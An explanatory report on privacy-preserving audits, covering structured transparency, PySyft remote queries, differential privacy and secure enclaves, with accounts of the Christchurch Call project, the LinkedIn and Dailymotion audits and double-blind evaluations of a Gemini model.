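# Trials of privacy-preserving audits with social media platforms, AI developers and safety institutes

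## Why outside audits of private systems stall, and what the trials tried instead

In a privacy-preserving audit, an outsider learns the answer to an agreed question about a private dataset or AI model without seeing the dataset or model itself. The organisation that holds the private material, called the owner, does not hand it over. Instead, an outside researcher writes the analysis, and software runs it on the material and returns only the result. When the audit is of an AI model, people usually call the outsider an evaluator.

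Since 2022 a handful of organisations have tried privacy-preserving audits. LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion opened logs from their recommendation systems to four outside researchers. The AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rehearsed a joint evaluation in 2024, and in 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test one of its proprietary models. Most of the trials ran on PySyft, an open-source Python library that the nonprofit OpenMined develops.

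### What each side stands to lose

An owner's worries about an audit depend on what it holds. A social media platform has logs of what individuals read, watched and clicked, and privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may prevent it from sharing them. An AI company has weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which in practice are the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who obtains the weights gets the benefit of that spending. Companies may also want to hide a model's design, training methods, training data and safeguard details. Some of their reasons are less creditable. Secrecy about training data can shield a company from copyright claims, and vagueness about versions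 lets it submit one model for testing and sell another.

Evaluators often need the things on that list. To find out the most harm a model could do, they want a version without safeguards. They also want the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, because these give a reliable score from far fewer runs. Owners hesitate to release these probabilities because an outsider can use them to infer parts of the model's design.

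Evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions. If the questions reach a model's training data, later scores rise without any gain in ability, which is known as benchmark contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of them, and another in which the score inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. These results show why an evaluator would rather not depend on a company's promise to keep questions confidential, though neither shows that a company trained on questions it received in confidence. Some test sets are also dangerous in themselves, because questions about cyberattacks or weapons may contain the knowledge they test for.

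Bucknall and colleagues use the term "privacy problem" for cases where one party needs something that the other wants to keep private, and "mutual privacy problem" for cases where this happens in both directions at once. They argue that existing ways of giving outsiders access mostly protect the owner and leave the evaluator exposed. Some audits, though, only need to protect one side. A researcher who counts which industries appear in LinkedIn's feed has no secret questions, so only the platform's data needs to be hidden. When an evaluator tests whether a model helps people build weapons, both sides have secrets. The trials took up the one-sided case first.

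### The three older routes

The most direct way to let somebody examine a system is to give them a copy, which they can then ask anything in private. But OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* says it is almost impossible to enforce limits on what people do with information once they have it, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The researcher also needs computing power and engineering time to rebuild the system elsewhere, and the copy may come to differ from the version in use, according to OpenMined's entry in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*.

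This route blocks, for example, a test of Google's Gemini model on secret questions, run on the evaluator's own computers. Such a test would protect the questions but expose the model's weights. Evaluators with close ties to a company sometimes get access to weights for other kinds of test, but Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

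A visit on site keeps the material in the owner's building. At the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a researcher with special sworn status enters without any electronic devices, analyses the data on a secure computer, submits the code to a staff member and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, the staff member runs the code and sends the output. This protects the data well, but it requires vetting, travel and waiting, and it shuts out people who cannot get to the building. It also fails when the evidence is held in several places. For example, a study of whether the pictures that a social media app recommends lead teenagers to skip meals would need the app owner's recommendation logs and health data, which hospitals or schools may have. A visit to any one of them yields only part of the evidence, and an intermediary that all of them trust to hold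 everything is hard to find.

An interface is a web service that lets outsiders put certain kinds of questions to a system that stays with its owner. It costs little to run once it exists, and many researchers can share it. But they can ask only what the owner built it to answer, and a company can decline to extend it because of the cost. With a language model, the owner can also read the questions, because they arrive on its servers as plain text. ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a fully held-out set of problems and a "semi-private" set, but its testers ran OpenAI's o3 model only on the semi-private set. Bucknall and colleagues attribute that choice to the risk of exposing the held-out problems through the company's interface.

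Testing a proprietary model therefore meant that one side had to take a risk. Google DeepMind (2026), announcing its own trial, wrote that either the evaluators had to hand over their prompts or the company had to hand over its weights. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) acknowledge that outsiders completed studies under the older arrangements, but add that this work typically required lengthy legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits on the questions, none of which scales easily.

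### Structured transparency

Much of this stems from what *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the copy problem. Anyone who shares information loses technical control over how it is used and can rely only on law and reputation. A related difficulty is bundling, where one piece of information can't be verified without revealing others. A driver's licence shown at a bar proves the holder's age but also reveals their name and address, and a birth date cut out of the card would not be accepted as proof.

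Structured transparency is a proposal to control who learns what from a computation, instead of deciding only whether to share the inputs. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it and what they can do with the knowledge. The idea is much older than the term. A secret ballot lets the public learn the count without learning how any individual voted, and a sniffer dog can indicate that a suitcase is safe without revealing what is in it.

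Trask, Bluemke and colleagues divide the aim into five parts and illustrate them with a letter. An envelope provides input privacy, because the postal service can carry the message without reading it. The writer provides output privacy by leaving sensitive matters out of the text. A signature provides input verification by tying the contents to a person, and a wax seal provides output verification by showing that nobody tampered with the letter on the way. Flow governance concerns who has authority over the whole arrangement, as when the letter travels in a safe and only the recipient has the combination.

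In an audit, input privacy keeps the logs or weights hidden while a program works on them, and output privacy stops the result from exposing anyone. Verification gives the researcher grounds to believe that the answer came from running the agreed code on the real system. Governance determines who must approve the computation. The paper describing the framework acknowledges that it doesn't address whether the rules themselves are good, and that a company could use the same tools to manipulate its customers while keeping their data fully private. It also acknowledges that no technique can fully solve the copy problem, because a researcher who has an answer can repeat it to anyone.

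### The tools

In remote execution, the researcher writes a program to run on the owner's private data. The owner reads it and, if satisfied, lets it run and releases the output. The researcher can request any analysis that can be written as a program, but never sees the data. In the simplest setup that OpenMined describes, the researcher therefore has to trust that the data are genuine and that nobody has swapped or altered them.

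Researchers find it hard to write programs for data they cannot see, so data owners give them mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented values. A mock log of video views, for example, has the right columns and formats but lists invented viewers. Researchers can debug freely against mock data, but it can also mislead them, as it did at LinkedIn, where *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the real data was far messier.

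Differential privacy limits what results reveal about any one person. Without it, someone who learns the average salary of fifty people, and then the average without one of them, can calculate that person's salary. The method adds calibrated random noise to each result, so that the answer is likely to be much the same whether or not any one person is in the data. Each answer still reveals a little, so the data's owner sets a privacy budget, written as epsilon, that caps the total privacy loss across all queries. The noise does little to protect trade secrets, because a competitor may learn a good deal from an accurate finding about how a recommendation system treats a million users, even if the finding exposes none of them.

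A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Two parties can each send a secret into it, such as a model and a set of test questions, and receive only the result they agreed on. This makes a double-blind evaluation possible, in which the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the owner never sees the test questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, cites a speed loss of under 5% for enclaves on NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor used to run large models. Both parties must still trust that the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude, and researchers have found ways to attack earlier enclaves.

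Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of exactly which software an enclave is running. The chip signs with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract, and each party sends its secret only after checking the statement against the software it agreed to. The statement can cover both the firmware and the base image, the package of software that the enclave loads. *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes that including the base image makes revocation possible when someone discovers a vulnerability. Attestation does not establish that the software is harmless, since a program that sent the test questions to the owner would produce an equally valid statement. Somebody still has to read the code or restrict what it can do.

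### OpenMined, PySyft and the trials

Andrew Trask, first author on the structured transparency paper, is a member of OpenMined, which has worked on PySyft since 2017. In PySyft, the owner of private material runs a server called a Datasite (a "domain server" in earlier versions) on its own infrastructure and loads it with the material and a mock version. Outside researchers connect to the Datasite, develop their code on the mock version and submit the code for approval. The 2024 and 2026 trials added an enclave, to which both sides sent their material.

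Most of what is publicly known about the trials comes from people who took part in them. OpenMined staff co-wrote the accounts of the LinkedIn, Anthropic and Gemini work, and Trask lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations in the report on Gemini. Beers and Toner write from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding and support from the center. The accounts also differ on the number of platforms involved. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter as well as those with LinkedIn and Dailymotion, while *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* records deployments at only two platforms in a project that ended on 11 November 2023.

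The table uses the lower count. It includes a demonstration from *third party evals* by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, are also new in the 2026 entries.

| Date | Who asked | What was private | Protection | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Four outside researchers | LinkedIn's and Dailymotion's logs of user interactions with their recommendation systems | Remote execution, mock data, differential privacy | Wagh and colleagues |
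| Date unconfirmed | EleutherAI with OpenMined | A language model's training data, in an illustrative search for three relatively benign biological agents | Remote queries | EleutherAI |
| May 2024 (beta programme) | Outside researchers | Reddit's data | Access through OpenMined's software | Beers and Toner |
| 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute, with Anthropic as owner | Only public stand-ins: the GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset | Mock data, secure enclave, attestation | Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues |
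| 2026 | AVERI, using MLCommons prompts | The weights of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the unreleased prompts | Secure enclave, attestation | Trask, Messing and colleagues |
| 2026 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | The weights of the same Gemini model, and the institute's own prompts | Secure enclave, attestation | Trask, Messing and colleagues |

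## The Christchurch Call project and its remote query system, 2022–2023

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report later found that material he found online had helped radicalise him. Two months after the attack Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Governments, technology companies and civil society groups have joined it.

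One commitment was to review the algorithms that may steer users towards such content. Members negotiated for a long time over how outsiders could take part, because the companies raised concerns about privacy, security and trade secrets. By September 2022 Ardern was telling her Cabinet that the Call had made extremist content less visible, but that there was too little independent research on how algorithms choose what people see. She proposed paying OpenMined to develop a tool for that research (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Christchurch Call Research Partnership*, 2022).

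### Twitter's earlier experiment

OpenMined already had a social media partner, Twitter. In October 2021, Twitter had published an internal study of whether its recommendation algorithm gave political content more reach than a chronological timeline did. The study covered millions of tweets by elected officials in seven countries. According to the United Nations' *UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (2023), it found that the algorithm amplified officials' tweets, and that it amplified the political right more than the left in every country except Germany.

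The study did not explain the difference. Twitter's machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability team (META, unrelated to Facebook's parent company) wanted to know whether the algorithm's design favoured some accounts or whether the pattern came from users' behaviour. Outsiders could do little to help because Twitter had released only aggregate figures, not the underlying data on how people had engaged with tweets.

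On 20 January 2022 Twitter announced that it would work with OpenMined on the problem. Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* set out a first milestone, in which outsiders would replicate the study on synthetic data generated to resemble the original. Twitter hoped to open the real data afterwards. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* called for pilots in realistic settings before anyone relied on these methods for public accountability.

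The system they tried worked differently from the one that LinkedIn and Dailymotion later used. A researcher received a pointer, an object that stands in for a dataset on the owner's server, and could calculate with it as if it were an ordinary table of numbers. The results stayed on the server until the researcher requested them through a differential privacy system, which added noise and deducted the privacy loss from a budget. The software set the limits, so the owner did not have to trust the researcher to choose a suitable amount of noise.

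OpenMined also kept a separate privacy budget for each person in the data. Ordinary accounting deducts the worst-case privacy loss of each query from everyone's budget. Individual accounting deducts less for people whose records barely affect the answer, so the same total budget allows more queries. The UN guide reports that the system could track millions of these budgets, and that nobody had previously demonstrated such a system at large scale. But the trial used only synthetic data, so it tested whether the software could handle the volume, up to about a billion rows in the largest set, and put no real person's privacy at risk.

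### Partners, money and aim

Ardern and Macron announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in September 2022, at a summit in New York. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft. OpenMined was to build the software. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, had spent the previous year asking companies to let it study the effects of their recommendation systems. GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes the Initiative as a pilot of the kind GPAI had been advocating.

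*Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (Hearn, 2022) reproduced the official announcement. The partners planned about nine months of work, costing roughly US$1.5 million. OpenMined would build the software, test it on synthetic data, and then let trusted partners use it on real datasets. The partners described the software as a way to give researchers access to data, and acknowledged that it would not by itself reveal everything about what algorithms do. They wanted it to work across several platforms at once because independent studies had typically looked at one platform at a time.

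New Zealand's Cabinet approved NZ$917,000, a little over US$500,000 at the time. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. Together these cover about two thirds of the planned cost. The Cabinet paper describes the project as jointly funded with the US government, Twitter and Microsoft, but the announcement gave no amounts for these partners. Reuters' *NZ's Ardern says Christchurch Call anti-online hate project gets new tech investments* (2022) called the investment "an undisclosed sum".

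Twitter's main contribution was to be its amplification study. At the end of the first phase, trusted partners were to use the software to replicate the study's findings on Twitter's own data. This would have been a good test because outsiders could have checked their answers against the published results. Microsoft was looking for a way to try the software on a different platform, and LinkedIn, which it owns, later became one of the two platforms that took part.

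RNZ reported in *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022) that neither Meta nor TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had joined the project, and that services such as Telegram and Rumble had never been part of the plan. Without Meta, the project could not examine Facebook, where the attacker had livestreamed the attack. Evan Henshaw-Plath, who had helped create the company that became Twitter, told RNZ that researchers needed to be able to see and compare the algorithms, but that only regulation would change how the companies behaved.

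### What became of Twitter's part

Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022, about five weeks after the Initiative's launch. Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had welcomed it on Twitter's behalf, was among the first people he fired. The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* (2022) reported that Ardern, when asked about the project, said she hoped Musk would keep to his stated principle of transparency, but conceded that they were "in a bit of unknown territory".

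Musk then dismissed the transparency teams and closed the interface through which researchers had collected Twitter data, according to *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. On 31 March 2023 the company published much of the source code of its recommendation algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the release left out the trained models and the user data. The algorithm learns from that data how to rank tweets, so outsiders could read how the system was put together but could not measure what it had recommended to whom, which is what the amplification study had done.

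Records of the project differ on Twitter's involvement. The UN guide, published in February 2023 after the change of ownership, lists the Twitter trial as an "ongoing proof of concept" on synthetic data, with real data to follow in a later phase. OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*, which marked the guide's release, also calls the partnership ongoing. Beers and Toner include Twitter in the 2023 phase, but OpenMined's entry in the UK government's portfolio of assurance techniques leaves it out. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, a summary of the project's technical report, names only LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

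These accounts are consistent if Twitter's collaboration never got beyond synthetic data. Beers and Toner would then be counting everyone who worked with OpenMined, while the UK entry would include only the platforms where outsiders queried real logs. None of the accounts describes an outside researcher getting an answer from Twitter's real data, and none gives a date when the company's part ended. The takeover is the obvious explanation for why no more was heard of the planned replication, but the evidence is circumstantial.

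In July 2023 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told ministers in its *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023) that layoffs at the big platforms had put pressure on resources for new initiatives. By then Ardern had left office and become the government's unpaid special envoy for the Call, and her duties included delivering the Initiative. The project's first phase ended nearly fourteen months after the launch.

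### One query, step by step

LinkedIn and Dailymotion used a simpler arrangement than the pointers of the Twitter trial. Researchers submitted whole programs, and the platform's staff read them before anything ran. Suppose, for example, that a researcher wants to know what share of a video platform's viewers have watched at least one political video because the platform recommended it.

The platform installs a Datasite server in its own cloud account and loads its viewing log, which has one row per view and columns for the viewer's ID, the video's topic and how the viewer reached it. It can also connect the server to internal tools so that researchers can call them remotely. It then adds a mock log with the same columns and a few thousand invented rows, creates an account for the researcher and sets a privacy budget, in this example an epsilon of 3.

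The researcher logs in from a notebook, an interactive document that runs Python, and sees the column names and the invented rows. Familiar data analysis libraries work as usual, so the program can be short:

```python
def reach(views):
    recommended = views[views["source"] == "recommended"]
    politics = recommended[recommended["topic"] == "politics"]
    return politics["viewer_id"].nunique(), views["viewer_id"].nunique()
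```

The code keeps the views that came from a recommendation, narrows them to political videos, and counts the distinct viewers. It then counts all the viewers in the log. On the mock log it might return 312 and 1,000. Those numbers don't describe the platform, but they show that the program runs and returns what the researcher intended.

The researcher submits the function with a statement of its purpose, and the server alerts the platform. Staff there can read both in their own time, so the system does not keep the researcher's question secret from the platform. An employee checks that the code does what the statement claims and that it returns two totals and no individual rows, then approves or rejects it. Dailymotion followed the same order, according to Beers and Toner. Its researchers proposed a topic and supplied the code with an explanation of how they would investigate the question.

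Once the employee approves, the function runs on the real log inside the platform's cloud account. Suppose the true counts are 412,036 and 2,000,000. The server adds random noise to each before releasing them. Adding or removing one viewer changes either count by at most one, and the owner has set epsilon to 0.5 for each. A standard method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like but more sharply peaked curve. Its scale is the largest change one person can make divided by epsilon, which here is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The noise then shifts a count by no more than six viewers about 95% of the time.

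The researcher might receive 412,039 and 1,999,998, and conclude that recommendations brought political videos to 20.6% of viewers. The researcher never sees the log or the exact totals. The platform, which controls the server, can see everything, including the result and the remaining budget of 2.

The noise limits how much an answer can reveal about any one viewer. With an epsilon of 0.5, any given value of a noisy count is at most about 1.65 (*e* to the power 0.5) times as likely with the viewer in the log as without them. For the two counts together, the limit is *e* to the power 1, or about 2.7.

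OpenMined, which makes the software, argues that the arrangement also frees researchers from legal liability because they never see the underlying data. A related legal question was unsettled in July 2023, according to that month's New Zealand update. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to seek platform data, but authorities were still working out how to provide it while complying with privacy law.

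### Where the system can break

The most ordinary failure comes from a mismatch between the mock log and the real one. Suppose the mock log labels every recommended view "recommended", but the platform's mobile app writes "rec". The function would miss every recommended view from the app and return a figure that was far too low, without any error message. A researcher who could open the real log would quickly spot the problem, but a remote researcher has to suspect it first and then submit another query to list the labels in use, which requires another review and may use some of the budget.

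Making mock data more realistic helps only up to a point. The UN guide describes how Britain's Office for National Statistics built a synthetic version of its Covid infection survey to find faults in a program that estimated infection rates. The office had designed the data to trigger the same faults as the real survey, yet the program ran on it without errors. Analysts found the cause by looking for statistical features that only the real data had. This required access to the real data, which researchers using PySyft do not have. More realistic mock data may also disclose more about the original.

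Code review is also a weak point, because a harmless-looking change to the code can undo the privacy protection. If the researcher counted political views instead of political viewers, one person who had watched 5,000 recommended political videos would change the total by 5,000, and noise with a scale of 2 would not hide that person. The server would need a scale of 10,000, or the code would have to cap how many views each person can contribute. A reviewer might catch this in four lines of code, but would find it much harder in several hundred lines that train a statistical model. Reviewers also need to know enough about differential privacy to look for it.

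One answer is to let software do the checking, as in the Twitter trial. A later experiment with national statistical offices, also described in the UN guide, used OpenMined's network to add up trade figures from several countries without a compliance officer approving each query. Automatic checks suit sums and averages, because software can work out how much one record could change the result. This is much harder for arbitrary programs written by researchers. The LinkedIn and Dailymotion project included both manual and automated forms of differential privacy. OpenMined reasoned that organisations new to the technique would be more comfortable starting by hand and could automate later to handle more queries.

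Even correct code can reveal too much if researchers run enough of it. Averaging a hundred answers to the same noisy count would cut the typical error from about three viewers to about 0.3, which is small enough to detect one person's presence. The budget prevents this. At 0.5 per count, the example's budget of 3 runs out after six counts, including the two already spent. But the UN guide describes budgets that limit each researcher separately, and researchers can share answers. Two people with a budget of 3 each could together reach 6, which raises the maximum factor by which the answers can shift the odds about one viewer from about 20 to about 400. An owner who expects researchers to share answers has to cap the total across all of them. Staff also have to decide whether to release commercially awkward findings, such as the 20.6%.

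### How ready PySyft was

According to the UK portfolio entry, written after the project's first phase ended, PySyft was still under active development and not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. OpenMined asked anyone interested in early access to contact it through its Slack channel.

This fits the original plan, which left a system ready for general use to later phases. But it weakens another claim in the same entry, that the project showed privacy, security and intellectual property to be "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. The evidence came from four researchers at two platforms, using software that other organisations could not yet safely run on private data by themselves. The project shows that a willing company could open its logs to remote queries with the developer's support. It provides much less evidence about what a company would need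 to do this alone, or how the costs would change with hundreds of researchers.

The finished system was also narrower than the one the partners had announced. The 2022 plan included secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, and would have allowed a single study across platforms. OpenMined's summary of the technical report lists two main tools, PySyft for the remote queries and OpenDP, a separate open-source library, for differential privacy. Researchers could compare the two platforms' results, but the report leaves the study of how content spreads between platforms to future work.

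## The audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion

Four researchers, three in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, tried the remote query system on real logs. They analysed more than 80 million records, about 70 million from LinkedIn and 10 million from Dailymotion, without seeing any individual record. According to OpenMined's entry in the UK government's portfolio of assurance techniques, one researcher first gathered descriptive statistics from both platforms, and the others built their projects on those figures.

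Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia described the audits in the project's technical report, *AI Transparency in Practice* (2024). They also co-wrote the later paper by Wagh and colleagues, which presents the audits as one demonstration of a broader scheme for analysing data without collecting it in one place. OpenMined and OpenDP, the project whose software added noise to LinkedIn's results, each published a shorter summary. These accounts give the same main figures but differ on whether noise was also added to Dailymotion's results.

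### What LinkedIn opened up

LinkedIn let the researchers query data from the algorithm that ranks posts in its members' feeds. According to OpenDP, each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. The posts were public, and Wagh and colleagues describe the data as real but anonymised. The posts fell into 18 industry categories, and the researchers also used fields for educational attainment and exposure to job advertisements.

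The team asked whether some industries were more visible than others and how the choice of recommendation algorithm affected the job advertisements people saw. Researchers who study a platform without its cooperation can see only what its pages display and often have to guess users' characteristics. LinkedIn's log had the fields the team needed, on a scale that outsiders could hardly match.

LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP's library. Its data managers set the privacy budget, and the software automatically applied the limit to each request. LinkedIn had already invested in differential privacy for the statistics that tell authors who viewed their posts. In AdExchanger's *Getting Practical But Not Personal With Differential Privacy*, Ryan Rogers of LinkedIn described the method as a spectrum, with more noise giving stronger privacy but less accurate answers.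 The right amount depends on how much risk a company accepts, what it wants to learn and how sensitive the data are.

### What the noise guarantees

For the method itself, Wagh and colleagues cite a 2014 textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, and the definition is short. Take two datasets, A and B, that are identical except that one has a record the other lacks. A program M that adds randomness to its results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

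```
P(M(A) is in S)  ≤  e^ε × P(M(B) is in S)
```

P stands for probability, and *e* is a constant of about 2.718. Either dataset can be A, so the rule applies in both directions. When epsilon is 0.1, *e* to the power 0.1 is about 1.105, so including a record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Even someone who knew every other record in the log would learn almost nothing from the answer about whether that record was included.

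Suppose a researcher counts the people in the log whose top-ranked post came from the construction industry, with epsilon at 0.1 and one row per person. One person changes the count by one, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 and a standard deviation of about 14 (the scale times the square root of two). An error of 14 is 0.14% of a true count of 10,000, small enough to ignore, but 28% of a true count of 50. With a true count of 50, the published figure would fall below 20 or above 80 one time in twenty.

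The noise stays the same size however large the count, so the method favours broad questions. LinkedIn's 70 million rows average about 3.9 million per industry, and an error of 14 is negligible in a count that large. The same error matters a great deal in a small count, such as the number of lawyers in one city who saw one kind of advertisement.

How a researcher frames the questions also affects how much of the privacy budget they use. If each post belongs to a single industry, adding or removing one row changes only one of the 18 counts, so the researcher can request all 18 with noise of that size on each and use 0.1 in total. If the same row could appear in every count, the 18 counts would use 1.8. With a total budget of 1, the researcher could request the full set of industry counts ten times but could not complete the overlapping counts even once. Calculations on answers that the platform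 has already released use no more of the budget, so the team could reuse the first researcher's statistics freely.

None of the summaries gives the epsilon LinkedIn chose or the number of queries the researchers ran. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how well LinkedIn's differential privacy protected records. An epsilon of 10, for example, allows a result to be about 22,000 times more likely with a record than without it, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. Wagh and colleagues describe a privacy budget for each request. Unless LinkedIn also capped the total, a hundred requests with an epsilon of 0.1 each would have added up to an epsilon of 10.

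LinkedIn is not unusual in this. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025), a survey of how organisations set these parameters, found that epsilon values vary more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their choices. It supports the idea of a public register of epsilon values.

### Sessions and people

The example above assumed one row per person, but LinkedIn's log had one row per session, so regular users had many rows. The word "record" in the definition can therefore mean a single session or all of one user's sessions. LinkedIn's choice between the two makes a large difference to the privacy of the people in the log.

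If a woman has 50 sessions in the data and the software protects single rows at an epsilon of 0.1, an outsider cannot tell whether she opened her feed on a particular Tuesday. Across all her sessions, however, epsilon rises to 50 × 0.1 = 5, and her presence can shift the odds by a factor of up to about 148, compared with about 1.1 for one session. The results could then reveal a steady pattern in her use of the site, such as a feed full of job advertisements from a competitor of her employer.

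To protect all of a user's rows, rather than each row separately, the software has to cap the number of rows that each user contributes and add enough noise to hide them all together. With a cap of 50 rows and an epsilon of 0.1, the noise has a scale of 500 and a standard deviation of about 707. That is 7% of a count of 10,000, but far larger than a count of 50. For an average industry, with 3.9 million rows, it is about 0.02%. LinkedIn could therefore have protected whole people in the industry analysis with almost no effect on the findings from the noise. However, the cap discards the extra sessions of the heaviest users, which skews the results towards people who visit less often.

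The summaries don't make clear whether the privacy guarantee covered whole users or only single rows of the log. OpenDP writes that the arrangement protected "user privacy", and OpenMined uses similar words, which suggests a guarantee for whole users, but neither mentions a cap on rows per user. LinkedIn knew how to give this stronger guarantee, because its Audience Engagement API, which gives marketers statistics on what members read, protects each user as a whole. But anonymising the log may have prevented it here. Software can cap a person's rows only if something in the log, such as a scrambled ID, links that person's sessions. If LinkedIn had removed every identifier, OpenDP's library could have protected only single rows, unless LinkedIn had limited the sessions per user before loading the log.

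On this evidence, it is safest to assume that the noise hid individual sessions, and that protecting a person across all their sessions also depended on anonymising the data and on the researchers never seeing individual rows.

The log also contains information about the author of each post. A post that topped 100,000 feeds accounts for 100,000 rows, so noise that hides one viewer does not hide how many feeds the post topped. The posts were public, so this exposes less than a reader's history would, though authors may not want competitors to know their reach.

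### Where the mock data misled

Wagh and colleagues write that the team could not have run its LinkedIn queries without mock data, but that the mock data sometimes misled the team. It was smaller than the real log, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, whereas the real values had long tails and many outliers.

This kind of mismatch is particularly awkward with differential privacy. Suppose a researcher wants the average number of job advertisements that people saw. The noise depends on the most that one person can change a total, so the researcher has to set a ceiling, and the software lowers any larger value to it. A ceiling of 20 looks safe if no value in the mock data exceeds 20, but it makes the average too low if some real values run into the thousands. A ceiling of 5,000 would leave most of those values unchanged but multiply the noise by 250.

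The researchers worked around the problem by sending requests to the real log and adjusting their analysis as they learned more about the shape of its data from each answer. This used some of the privacy budget, and LinkedIn could have reduced the amount by publishing a noisy summary of each column at the start, including its minimum and maximum values.

Wagh and colleagues' proposed scheme also allows the mock version to contain a few real samples or an old snapshot, with looser privacy rules, but researchers would then see real people's data. The neat bell curves in LinkedIn's mock data suggest that the company generated the values.

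### What the industry figures show

For the main LinkedIn result, the researchers compared each industry's share of the posts in the log with its share of American jobs, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Technology, finance and law had a share of posts two to three times their share of jobs. Service industries and government had a smaller share of posts than of jobs, by similar factors. Noise cannot explain gaps this large in counts that run to millions.

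Wagh and colleagues describe the result both as a skew in who participates on the platform and as a sign that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. The evidence supports only the first description. Office workers are more likely than cooks or builders to have a LinkedIn account and to post on it. If software workers held 5% of jobs but wrote 15% of LinkedIn's posts, an algorithm that picked posts at random would show software workers' posts at three times their share of jobs without favouring them.

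To measure the algorithm's contribution, a researcher has to compare the posts it placed at the top with the posts it could have placed there. LinkedIn's log, as OpenDP describes it, contained only the posts placed at the top. Twitter's internal study of political content had addressed this problem by comparing the algorithm's timeline with a chronological one. LinkedIn's members also live all over the world, so American jobs are a poor benchmark unless the log covered only American users, which is unclear from the summaries.

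OpenMined says the researchers analyzed how job postings were spread across industries, but neither its summary nor the paper by Wagh and colleagues gives a figure for this or reports a finding about education.

### Approval by hand at Dailymotion

Dailymotion's data consisted of about 10 million records of video recommendations. Beers and Toner report that the dataset linked each video's ID, title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. Wagh and colleagues add that the researchers used view counts, a marker showing which of three algorithms had made the recommendation, and a "suggestiveness score" that Dailymotion calculated from signs of violence and sexual content.

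Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed every query before it ran, including the code and the researchers' explanation of it, whereas LinkedIn relied on an automatic limit. Human reviewers can consider problems that noise does not address. For example, they can refuse a query whose answer would reveal a trade secret, or ask what an unusual line of code is for.

Reviewers are much worse at noticing what several harmless answers reveal together. Two counts that differ by a single viewer expose that viewer, and staff who approve them a week apart may not spot the connection. Noise at an epsilon of 0.1 on each count would have given the difference an error of about 20, enough to hide any one viewer. Manual approval also takes staff time for every query, while automatic noise takes almost none until the privacy budget runs out.

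Dailymotion may have needed noise less than LinkedIn did. The data fields mentioned in these accounts describe videos, so they mainly expose the uploaders, who have already published the videos. But according to OpenMined's portfolio entry, which doesn't specify the platform, the project's data included personal information about users.

### Did Dailymotion's results carry noise?

Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion, unlike LinkedIn, chose manual approval for each query, and that approval and access controls gave enough protection. But the portfolio entry describes queries to both platforms with differential privacy guarantees, under a budget that the owner set and PySyft enforced. OpenMined's summary also lists OpenDP's library as one of two key technologies in the audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

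Wagh and colleagues are also inconsistent. A few lines after explaining Dailymotion's choice, they say that one of its results, a measure of how concentrated the recommendations were, came from a "differentially private" calculation.

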